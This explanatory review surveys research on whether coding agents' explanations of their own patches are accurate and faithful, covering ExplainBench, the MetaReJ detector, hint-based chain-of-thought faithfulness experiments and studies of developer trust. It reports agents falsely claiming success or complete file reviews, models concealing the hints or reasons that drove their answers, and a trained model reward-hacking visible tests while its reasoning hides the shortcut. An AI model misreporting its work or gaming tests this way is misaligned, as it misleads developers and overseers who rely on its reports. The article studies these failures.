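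The agents' design may explain much of the ranking. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and determines when it stops. According to ITBear's *AI代码助手“说一套做一套”* (2026), another Chinese report on the paper, OpenHands requires the model to submit a structured explanation when it finishes. The corresponding tool in trae-agent has no field for an explanation, and trae-agent's explanations often omit information or oversimplify. Refact also did fairly well, and its instructions list what an explanation should contain. Sina reports that mini-SWE-agent neither requires an explanation nor mentions its importance.

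*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) shows why this complicates comparisons between models. Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. For the same model, the success rate differed by at most eight percentage points between harnesses, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A harness can therefore have little effect on whether the code works but a large effect on other things, which could include explanation quality. If it does affect explanations that much, the ExplainBench ranking reflects differences between harnesses more than differences between models.

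### Vague about details and confident about success

All five agents tended to do better on questions about the whole program than on local ones. OpenHands, for example, scored 0.723 on the intended behaviour of the whole program but 0.353 on intended local behaviour. ITBear gives averages of 0.62 and 0.38 across the agents. An agent may correctly explain that `dedupe` should keep the order but not give enough detail for a reader to work out what `result` should contain at a particular line.

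Missing information lowers these scores, so they don't measure the share of statements that are true. A short explanation can lose many points without containing anything false. On questions about the intended behaviour of the whole program, trae-agent's explanations lacked necessary information in 32% of cases and misled the reader in only about 5%. How serious an omission is depends on what the developer wants to know.

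The agents made more serious errors when explaining their own patches. One of Lingxi's patches changed a method that never ran in the test that reproduced the bug, so the patch could not have fixed it. Yet its explanation said the patch completely solved the problem, was robust and would not break older code. ITBear attributes 32% of the errors about actual local behaviour to agents changing code unrelated to the bug.

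ITBear reports that the agents claimed the tests passed in 79.3% of cases where the repair had failed. The figure was 83% for Lingxi and mini-SWE-agent. The same article elsewhere puts false claims of a successful repair at 73%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but Pan and colleagues also write that explanations often present incorrect patches as correct.

At such a rate, a claim of success tells the developer very little. Suppose an agent repairs 73% of bugs, always claims success when it succeeds, and also claims it in 79% of its failures. Before reading the explanation, the developer should expect a bad patch 27% of the time. After reading a claim of success, the chance of a bad patch is

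(0.27 × 0.79) / (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.79),

or about 23%. The explanation has barely changed what the developer should believe, however convincing it sounds.

### An agent that audits explanations

Pan and colleagues also built a second agent that runs more tests on a patch and uses the results to revise the explanation. In the running example, it might run `dedupe` on [3, 1, 2, 3], find that the order is still wrong, and correct the claim. The patch stays the same, so any improvement comes from the revised explanation.

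The explanations of all five agents improved. ITBear reports that mini-SWE-agent's score on the intended behaviour of the whole program rose by 56.1%, and trae-agent's score on actual local behaviour rose by 12%. An audit cost about $0.05. Of the revisions, 46% added a comparison of the program's behaviour before and after the patch, 26% stated what the patch left unchanged, and 5% added unusual cases.

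This is the best evidence that explanations can improve without better code. Some of the gain probably came from adding an explanation where there had been almost none, since the 56.1% comes from an agent that never required one. The auditor also adds the kind of information that ExplainBench tests, such as behaviour before and after a patch. A developer with other questions, such as why the agent chose this design, might benefit less.

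### Finding false explanations through contradictions

The audit agent needs tests that expose the problem. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues present MetaReJ, a method meant to detect false explanations without knowing the right answer. It works by questioning the model that wrote the explanation and looking for contradictions.

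They first collected 1,756 explanations from three systems that repair bugs. Two annotators with three to five years of experience judged each explanation, with access to the faulty program, the developers' patch, the model's patch and the tests. If they disagreed or were unsure, a more experienced third annotator joined the discussion. The first two annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78.

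| Repair system | Underlying model | Explanations | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | CodeLlama 13B | 431 | 87.5% |
| MORepair | CodeLlama 13B | 614 | 70.7% |
| ReInFix | GPT-4o | 711 | 57.1% |
| Total | | 1,756 | 69.3% |

One bug in the collection concerns a Java method that returns a string without checking whether it is null. ReInFix correctly identified the missing check and added it. ThinkRepair wrongly explained that returning the string was itself the mistake. Its patch was also wrong but passed all the available tests, so the false explanation was a useful warning of an error the tests missed.

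MetaReJ begins by making variants of the faulty program. It has 40 transformations that keep the program's behavior, including the bug, exactly the same, and 20 that change its behavior. It then runs the tests on the variants. An equivalent variant must fail the same tests as the original, and an altered one must fail different tests.

For `dedupe`, an equivalent variant might return `[*set(xs)]` instead of `list(set(xs))`. An altered variant might return `list(set(xs))[1:]`, which also loses an item. MetaReJ shows the model a variant together with the original patch, asks it to explain how to fix the variant, and then asks whether that explanation applies to the original program. The answers should follow two rules:

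- An explanation of how to fix an equivalent variant also applies to the original.
- An explanation of how to fix an altered variant does not apply to the original.

MetaReJ normally uses five variants of each kind. An answer that breaks its rule counts as 1, "Not Sure" counts as 0.5, and an answer that follows the rule counts as 0. The violation score is the average,

V = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀) / 10,

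and MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect if V is above 0.5. Suppose the model wrongly rejects three of the five explanations for equivalent variants, wrongly accepts two for altered variants, and is unsure about one more. The score is 5.5/10, or 0.55, so MetaReJ flags the explanation.

Both rules are necessary. A model that always answers "Yes" never breaks the rule for equivalent variants, so a check using only those would clear all of its explanations. It always breaks the rule for altered variants, so a check using only those would flag all of them. When Nguyen Tung and colleagues removed either kind of variant, the results became much worse. Even with both kinds, a model that always answers "Yes" would score exactly 0.5 and go undetected.

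The method assumes that a model that understands a bug well enough to explain it can also answer these questions correctly. In the researchers' tests, models that explained the bug correctly also answered correctly about 90% of the time. Some of the remaining errors may come from the variants. The altered version of `dedupe` loses an item but still scrambles the order, so a full explanation of how to fix it would partly apply to the original, and a sensible model could break the rule by answering "Yes".

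### Why a precision of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks

Precision is the share of flagged explanations that are incorrect. Nguyen Tung and colleagues report an average precision of 0.92 across the three systems. But because 69.3% of all the explanations were incorrect, a method that flagged every explanation would have a precision of 0.69, or 0.875 for ThinkRepair alone. DrHall, an older method in the comparison, flagged 98% of ThinkRepair's incorrect explanations and all of its correct ones, with a precision of 0.87.

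Precision also ignores the explanations that a method does not flag. The published rates for each system imply roughly these totals for MetaReJ:

| | Incorrect explanations | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 778 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 439 | 449 |

About 90% of the explanations that MetaReJ flagged are incorrect, slightly below the average precision the paper reports. Part of the difference comes from MORepair, for which the paper reports a precision of 0.91 but its other figures imply 0.86. About half of the explanations that MetaReJ did not flag (439 of 888) are also incorrect, so the absence of a flag is little reason to trust an explanation.

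The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) takes all four numbers into account. It is 1 if the method is always right, 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if it is always wrong. With TP and FP for the incorrect and correct explanations that the method flags, and FN and TN for those that it does not, the formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TN + FN)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)).

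The totals above give a coefficient of (778 × 449 − 90 × 439) / √(868 × 888 × 1,217 × 539), or about 0.44. The average of the three separate results is 0.39. The 439 missed explanations lower the coefficient but don't affect precision.

MetaReJ still did clearly better than the alternatives. SelfCheckGPT, which asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers, had an MCC between 0.05 and 0.17. Replacing the original model with Claude Opus 4.5 for the yes-or-no questions lowered MetaReJ's result by up to a third, although Claude is a much stronger model. Claude judged whether the follow-up explanations applied, not whether the original explanation was true, so this doesn't show that a strong model would be a poor judge of explanations in general.

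MetaReJ could become less useful as models improve. If only 20% of explanations were incorrect and its detection rates stayed the same, it would flag about 128 incorrect and 134 correct explanations in every thousand, so its precision would fall to about 49%. It may also catch a smaller share of the errors. MetaReJ caught 72% and 70% of the incorrect explanations from the two systems that use CodeLlama, but only 50% of those from the system that uses GPT-4o. The systems differ in other ways, but a more capable model may be more consistent in supporting a wrong explanation. MetaReJ also needs about 32,000 tokens per explanation, which is a lot for a check that misses many errors.

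### What summaries leave out

A reader may learn little about how code behaves, even from a true explanation. In a July 2026 experiment, an independent judge could answer 27 of 45 questions about the behaviour of code from the source, but only four from an English summary. Several models wrote the summaries, and those from a leading model did exactly as badly as those from a model with 3 billion parameters.

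This supports the view that better models alone will not solve the problem, although here the summaries leave things out rather than state falsehoods. A strong model might well summarise `dedupe` as "removes duplicates from a list", which is correct but doesn't tell a reader what happens to [3, 1, 2, 3]. A longer explanation written for that question could do much better. The experiment was about how much context agents need to edit code, so it doesn't show how well models explain a specific behaviour when asked.

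The low local scores in ExplainBench may have a similar cause. A short text cannot contain the value of every expression, so it must omit some detail. A system could supply some of the missing detail by letting the developer ask follow-up questions and running the code to answer them.

### Older and newer models

As of December 2026, most direct measurements of explanation accuracy are of old models, including Codex (2021), CodeLlama (2023) and GPT-4o (2024). ExplainBench is more recent, but it used agents with public results on SWE-bench Verified, and it appeared in July 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Nobody appears to have published results for these newer models on ExplainBench or on the questions that MetaReJ asks.

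OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). Ganhotra warns that scores on coding benchmarks can reflect flawed answers or material that models saw in training. A model that had seen the developers' fix could repair the bug and describe the intended behaviour from memory. That memory would help less when the model is asked what its own patch does, especially if the patch is wrong.

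Some evidence suggests that better coding models make fewer errors in their explanations. In the MetaReJ data, the system with the newest model had the lowest share of incorrect explanations, but that share was still 57.1%, and the three systems worked on partly different bugs. Reasoning behind patches that fail their tests also covers 35.7% less of a reference account than reasoning behind successful patches, and it has 94.1% more unsupported material. This difference may arise only because hard bugs lead to both bad reasoning and bad patches.

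The evidence from newer models is less encouraging, although it concerns agents' reports on their work more than their explanations of code. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, eight of them leading commercial ones, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, it claimed to have read everything or did not mention that it had skipped files. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Even the best model misled the user in 59% of its incomplete reviews.

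A lack of programming knowledge can't easily explain this result. The agent's own record shows which files it opened, and reporting that accurately should be much easier than predicting what a program does. An agent might lose track of the earlier part of the record in a long run, but Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* that agents often claimed to have read everything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file.

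When a coding agent wrongly claims that code works, it may be unable to detect the error. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on requests from 140 open-source projects. The agents completed 95% of requests when handling each one separately. But when asked whether an implementation was correct, they were right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. They usually declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even if those tests missed a mistake.

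Gupta's result is the clearest case of agents that code well but are less able to describe the code accurately. It also shows the practical consequences. In chains of 20 requests, each building on the last, the agents completed only 51%, and a request that followed an undetected mistake failed about twice as often. Telling an agent that its work was wrong and allowing one repair attempt raised the completion rate to 59%.

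Developers also meet these errors in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined real conversations in which an agent later admitted that its report had been false or unsupported. Agents most often overstated their success, and faulty technical explanations were a separate category. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages and nearly 13 minutes to deal with such a report. The study includes only errors that were discovered, so it does not measure how often reports are wrong.

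Changing how explanations are produced can improve them without changing the agent. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) compared two ways of explaining what an agent had done: asking a language model to explain the record directly, or first turning the record into a structured list of steps. Human raters considered 73% of the direct explanations reasonably complete, but in 46% of cases they disagreed that the explanation matched the record. In a small sample of 26 records, the structured method got higher ratings in 80 of 104 comparisons and lower ratings in one.

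Better coding can reduce the number of false explanations even if models do not get better at explaining. Sina reports that mini-SWE-agent repaired 59% of bugs, so it failed on 41%. According to ITBear, the agent falsely claimed that the tests passed in 83% of its failures, or about 34% of all its patches. If an agent failed on only 18% of bugs but made this false claim in the same share of its failures, the claim would accompany about 15% of its patches.

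A fair comparison would therefore run several generations of models in the same harness, require an explanation from each, and score failed patches separately from successful ones. If newer models falsely claimed success for a smaller share of their failed patches, they would be explaining better and not just failing less often.

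## Whether a true explanation must also be the real reason

An explanation may be wrong about why the model wrote the code even if an audit confirms its every statement about that code. People disagree about how much this matters.

On one view, a true explanation of code doesn't have to give the model's real reason for writing it, as long as someone has checked the claims about the code. A program runs the same way whatever led to it, just as a proof is valid however its author found it. Developers accept code from colleagues without knowing whether a design came from careful analysis or from habit, because they can test and review the result. People often make up reasons for their choices afterwards, so it seems unfair to demand more of a model.

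The opposing view is that an explanation should give the real reason the model wrote the code, because the developer will use the model again. A reason that didn't produce this code is a poor guide to what the model will write next, even if everything else in the explanation is true.

This is a claim about prediction, so researchers can test it. Pres and colleagues apply their consistency check to a chain of thought by changing the factor that it called decisive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead measures how much an explanation helps other models predict what the first model will do on similar questions:

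simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If the other models predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 percentage points. The paper reports that models' explanations do help with such predictions, so they contain some information about future behaviour. But many explanations can still be misleading even when the average gain is positive.

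### Planted hints

The best-known evidence that stated reasons can differ from real causes comes from hint experiments. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. This design is useful because the researcher introduces the likely cause of the answer, which is normally unknown.

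As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added features to prompts, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

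Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions about academic subjects, with hints that pointed to a particular option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the option, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. A second method counted keywords that refer to the hint and used three other models to judge unclear cases. The table shows five of the 12 models.

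| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint, according to Claude | Same, by keywords and three other models | Final answer mentions the hint, by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 85% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% | 80% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% | 30% |

The results depend heavily on the judge, so the percentages are not fixed properties of a model. For the professor's opinion, Claude found acknowledgement in 54% of cases and the second method in 97%. A model can mention the professor, claim to set the opinion aside and follow it anyway. A keyword search would count that as acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the model admits relying on the opinion would not. DeepSeek-R1's 75% is far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit,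 the model may have changed, and the judges used different criteria.

Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79% of cases, but acknowledged their own supposed earlier answer in only 36%. If this pattern extends to programming, it could be a problem for coding agents, which constantly see their own earlier decisions.

What a developer learns also depends on whether they read the model's reasoning or just its final answer. Across the 12 models, keywords appeared in about 88% of the reasoning texts but 29% of the final answers. An explanation after the code is part of the final answer, so it may omit a cause that the model stated in its reasoning. A follow-up paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), found that 11.8% of the influenced responses didn't acknowledge the hint in either place.

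### Whether an omission makes an account unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these experiments mistake incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones, when any readable account must be incomplete. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning texts that they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

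They also found that reasoning can pass on the effect of a hint without mentioning it. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write arguments for option B, and those arguments lead it to answer B, the arguments are real causes of the answer. But a reader who sees only the arguments will not expect the model to argue for option C when the professor prefers C.

Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many responses to each question. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. They interpret this as a sign that single explanations are merely compressed. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints in metadata or visual marks. The 90% figure is weak reassurance because a developer usually reads one explanation, and a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning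 it at least once in 16. The objection does show that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning irrelevant.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a reason in the model's own reasoning text instead of in the request. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where the answer nearly always included Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence into the reasoning that gave a reason to leave him out. Across 50 such lists, the expected item appeared in only 7% to 44% of responses after the insertion, depending on the model and the planted reason, so the reasoning text clearly influenced the answers.

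Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the models reported it in 1% to 18% of cases. When it was milder, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientists, they reported it in 14% to 71%. When they did not report the planted reason, they tended to give respectable but unrelated ones, such as a wish to cover different fields. Such a reason could describe the list accurately, though it was not why Einstein was missing.

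The lower rates are partly due to the method. Hao and colleagues report asking the question after every response with a planted reason, including those where the list still contained the item and the model had nothing to admit. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of the milder cases, so its admission rate of 35% could be as high as 63% among the lists that left it out. The same correction raises its rate for the hateful reason only from 5% to 7%.

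### A shortcut that the reasoning left out

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ran a similar test on code. They trained Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters to repair faulty programs, and rewarded them for passing tests that the models could see. The smaller model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. It had learned a shortcut that satisfied the visible tests without solving the problem. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never revealed the shortcut and instead described routine debugging, such as handling empty input.

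Jia and colleagues call reasoning complete if

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0,

where P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer. This means that once someone knows the reasoning, the prompt tells them almost nothing more about the answer. The shortcut fails this condition because the code depends on details of the visible tests that the reasoning leaves out. Taken literally, the condition is too strict for code, since a program may need a function name from the request that nobody expects the reasoning to repeat. They also require the reasoning to contain enough information to determine the answer, and the answer to change if the reasoning does.

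They then tried four other training methods. All used the same rewards but changed how the model learned from them.

| Training method | What changes when the model learns | Does the reasoning reveal the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | Almost never |
| Gradient Mask | Learning cannot directly strengthen the answer's links to the prompt | Almost never |
| Update Mask | The answer cannot draw directly on the prompt | Much more often |
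| FACT | The researchers disturb the model's internal representation of the prompt | Much more often |
| CoT Gradient | Only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the changes in the model | Nearly always, according to an AI judge |

The 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Jia and colleagues also used CoT Gradient to train a third model on mathematics problems without hints. When they later gave it wrong hints, it followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training, but the hint appeared in its reasoning in about 90% of those cases. So the method had taught the model more than how to report one particular shortcut. All these models are small by current standards, though, and the shortcuts were easy to recognise.

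The methods made the reasoning more faithful, but none of them eliminated the shortcut in the repaired programs or made the code more correct. The hidden tests exposed the faulty programs without any account of the model's reasons, so someone could argue that checking is enough. But a developer may have only the visible tests. "All the listed tests pass" would then be a true and well-supported statement about a program that doesn't work, and the reasoning might contain the only warning.

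### When the reasoning and the code disagree

Sometimes comparing the reasoning with the code is enough to show that the reasoning does not accurately describe the code. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,023 programs by DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and the reasoning that preceded each one.

| | Code passed its tests | Code failed |
|---|---|---|
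| Sound reasoning | 185 | 56 |
| Flawed reasoning | 25 | 757 |

Of the 210 programs that worked, 25 (11.9%) came after flawed reasoning. The paper reports an 18.5% chance of wrong code after sound reasoning, but its table gives 56 out of 241, or 23%. In both cases, the models did not simply carry out their written plans. When flawed reasoning leads to working code, the model may have corrected the mistake while writing the program, in which case its plan misdescribes the program. Some flaws may also have been harmless, such as a redundant step.

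The reasoning and the code were both good or both bad in 92% of cases, so the reasoning was usually a fair guide to whether the code was good. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the people judging the reasoning behind failed programs could see the error messages, which may have made them more likely to find a flaw.

Agreement between reasoning and code can be much worse in small models. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which wrote C++ functions from requirements documents, with a few steps of reasoning before each function. Among functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, such as making sure that an input is valid, the researchers' software found no check of any kind in 66.5%. The figure was 50.1% when the prompt asked for secure code. For one function that was supposed to validate a web page, the model's reasoning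 described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, but the function contained only comments and `return true`.

The software looks for typical patterns, so it can overlook an unusual check or count one unrelated to the reasoning. Functions were more likely to have a check when the reasoning mentioned one. With the secure prompt, 49.9% of those functions had a check, compared with 16.7% when the reasoning didn't mention one. But anyone who needs to know whether a function validates its input has to look at the code.

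### The argument from acting on a reason

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues on philosophical grounds that a true explanation is not enough to show that a model understands what it is doing. The explanation must also be coherent, match what happens and guide the model's actions. Philosophers say that a belief is based on a reason if the person holds it because of that reason. A student who gives the right answer but ignored the teacher's sound explanation does not know the answer, and the argument applies the same standard to models.

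The evidence comes from two tasks. In the first, a model adjusted how a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, optimized a program for speed. Its changes improved performance 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In the second, it adjusted the settings for training a neural network. Its changes succeeded 60% of the time, and its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time. So at least 31% of the compiler changes worked even though the explanation was wrong, and at least 30% of the training changes had a correct explanation but failed.

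In one compiler example, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor must fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. Chacón Sartori concludes that the model succeeded by luck and that models' outputs systematically lack the link between explanation and action.

The experiments don't establish whether the explanations guided the actions, because they measure only whether the explanations are correct and the actions succeed. The model may have made the compiler change because it expected fewer cache misses, in which case its explanation would be faithful even though it is false. In the training task, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training and responded by limiting the size of each update. The error rose from 0.77 to 1.17, but the response still makes sense as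 a reaction to the diagnosis, just as a doctor can choose a poor treatment because of a correct diagnosis.

To find out whether an explanation guided an action, researchers have to change the explanation and see whether the action changes. Hao and colleagues did this with reasoning written before the answer, and the answers usually changed. This is evidence against the claim that the link between explanation and action is systematically missing, at least for that kind of reasoning.

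Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the two tasks differ in many ways and that the measurements are only a proxy for real causes. The distinction between having a true reason and acting on it is still sound. But a developer can use correct code without deciding whether the model understands it, so the argument does not show when the real reason matters.

### What each question requires

The answer depends on whether the developer wants to know what the code does, why it is right for the task, or why the model wrote it this way.

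Once someone has checked that an explanation of what the code does is true, it doesn't also need to give the model's real reason for writing the code. For example, `list(set(xs))` turns [1, 0] into [0, 1] regardless of why the model wrote it. Faithful reasoning can still help a developer decide what to check, as it would have with the shortcut.

For an explanation of why the code is right for the task, checking that it is true is also mostly enough. A good argument for a design is still good even if the model never used it. For example, if a dictionary is the right choice because the user needs items kept in insertion order, that depends only on the user's needs and how Python works.

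Checking an explanation's claims is not always enough. An explanation can list three real advantages of a design and leave out a serious disadvantage, so checking each sentence does not show that the selection was fair. Some claims, such as that a design will be easy to maintain, are also hard to check. A developer may accept such a claim because the model appears to have compared the alternatives. If the model made no comparison, the developer has much less reason to believe the claim.

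Checking that an explanation is true does not show why the model wrote the code this way. Finding the reason requires evidence about the model, such as what it writes when someone changes the request.

### A library chosen out of habit

Suppose a developer asks for a program that summarises a large file of sales records. The model uses pandas, a popular Python library for tables of data, and explains that it chose pandas because it is much faster than going through the rows one by one in plain Python. The developer measures both and confirms this. The program is correct and fast enough for this file.

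If the model chose pandas for performance, it should consider something faster when the files become a hundred times larger. If it chose pandas out of habit, it will probably use pandas again and give the same true explanation. Asking for the program repeatedly, with and without a strict time limit, would help the developer tell which was the reason, if another library is known to be faster.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such habits in eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 525 Python tasks, the models used pandas for 58% of the computation tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. They also used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not need it. The main prompt told the models to use an external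 library, which might have encouraged this, but other versions of the prompt led to similar preferences.

Twist and colleagues also compared the models' advice with their code. They described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to respond very quickly. Each model ranked the best languages for each project and separately wrote initial code for it. In 33 of the 40 model-project combinations, the language the model used most was not the one it recommended most. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40, although the models did not rank it highly. A model can therefore correctly say which language is fastest and still write in another.

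Familiarity may not have been the cause. The models may have learned to favour Python because it is easy to read. They are also old, and Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that coding agents use a wider range of libraries in existing projects. But the mismatch shows that a model's sound advice about performance is weak evidence that performance determined its code.

Tests often miss the problems such habits cause. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a change can pass every test and still add a library that duplicates what the project already has or makes future updates harder. A hidden preference can also affect which companies a developer pays. According to *The Invisible Hand* (2025), models often write code that uses particular providers' services, such as Google Speech Recognition, and rarely use popular alternatives. They sometimes replace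 the service in a user's existing code. A model's explanation that the new service is accurate and easy to use could be true, and the developer would still not know that the model tends to choose that provider anyway.

A developer writing a single script can measure the speed of pandas and ignore why the model chose it. But a company whose agents choose libraries and services for hundreds of projects depends on how they make those choices, so it would learn more from varying the requests and seeing how the choices change than from checking each explanation.

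## Whether explanations help developers catch errors

Developers read explanations largely to decide whether to accept code. An explanation may help them decide by giving them something to check, but it may also just persuade them to accept more code, whether or not the code works. There is some reason to worry about persuasion, because preference training can reward models for writing convincing text.

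The usual goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how developers review changes written by AI, adds that the right level of trust depends on the task and the available evidence as well as on what the tool can do. To measure calibration, researchers need to know how often reviewers accept correct code and how often they accept faulty code. These invented figures show why one number is not enough:

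| What reviewers see | Correct patches accepted | Faulty patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 20% |
| Persuasive explanation | 85% | 55% |

The informative explanation widens the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect patches from 30 points to 60. The persuasive explanation raises both rates by 15 points, so reviewers are no better at telling good patches from bad. Yet in an experiment with only correct patches, the persuasive explanation would look better, with 85% of patches accepted against 80% for the informative one.

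### Convincing answers from ChatGPT

The study that Maninger and colleagues cited in 2023 for ChatGPT's error rate also tested whether programmers noticed the errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They checked its responses sentence by sentence and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. ChatGPT misunderstood the question more often than it invented facts or wrote broken code.

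Twelve programmers, all but one of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The researchers picked eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. They gave both answers the same formatting and showed them in random order. Participants had 20 minutes and averaged about five questions. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

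Participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Seven participants said the logical, thorough and readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, though the researchers found no significant relationship between knowing a topic and missing errors in it. Participants often missed errors they could have found only by setting up and running the code or reading long documentation. They asked for links to official documentation and a way to run the code inside the answer.

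These results support the 2023 problem statement only indirectly. Participants judged answers to other people's questions, not a model's explanations of code it had written for them. Nobody saw the answers without their explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed to the mistakes.

### More trust and more agreement

Later experiments varied the explanation itself. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated JavaScript solutions with or without comments. They measured adoption by comparing participants' submissions with the AI's code, instead of asking participants what they had used. Comments led programmers to adopt more of the AI's code, regardless of their expertise. Higher adoption alone doesn't show that comments help people recognise good code.

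Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, studied explanations of a reviewer's verdict. They showed 34 people, about half of them developers, nine proposed changes to a collection of Python algorithms. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Each participant saw three changes in each of three formats, decided whether to accept them, and then rated their trust in the system.

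| What participants saw | Average trust, out of 5 | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and written reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| The same, plus explanations attached to highlighted code | 3.99 | 77% |

Only two of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust was higher with the most detailed format than with the recommendation alone, and people followed the recommendation more often with written reasons than without them. The format did not significantly affect how long they took.

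GPT-4o's recommendation always matched what the project's maintainers had decided. Measured against those decisions, the written reasons helped people decide correctly. But the experiment included no wrong recommendations, so reasons that were only persuasive could have had the same effect.

Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations invite scrutiny, which could mean better calibrated trust. Every written response that doubted or disputed the AI's reasoning was about the most detailed format. One participant thought the explanation contradicted the AI's recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change. A careful reviewer should override a bad recommendation, but the maintainers had also rejected this change. A flaw in the study's random assignment paired some sets of changes with some formats more often than others, so differences between the changes may explain part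 of the result.

Research on other decision aids gives more reason to suspect that explanations persuade developers rather than help them catch errors. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right.

Reviewers also respond to cues unrelated to the code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked people to choose between two patches for each of four security flaws in Java programs. GPT-4o had written one patch in each pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, and both passed the relevant tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the patches, and let them change their choice.

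The 79 students and 14 professionals in the analysis abandoned their choice in 17% of cases when the researchers attributed it to a language model, compared with 6% when the researchers attributed it to a person. The whole difference came from the students, since professionals switched in two of 28 cases under each label. However, 14 people are too few to conclude that professionals ignore such labels. The statistical test also treated all 372 decisions as independent, although each person made four, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

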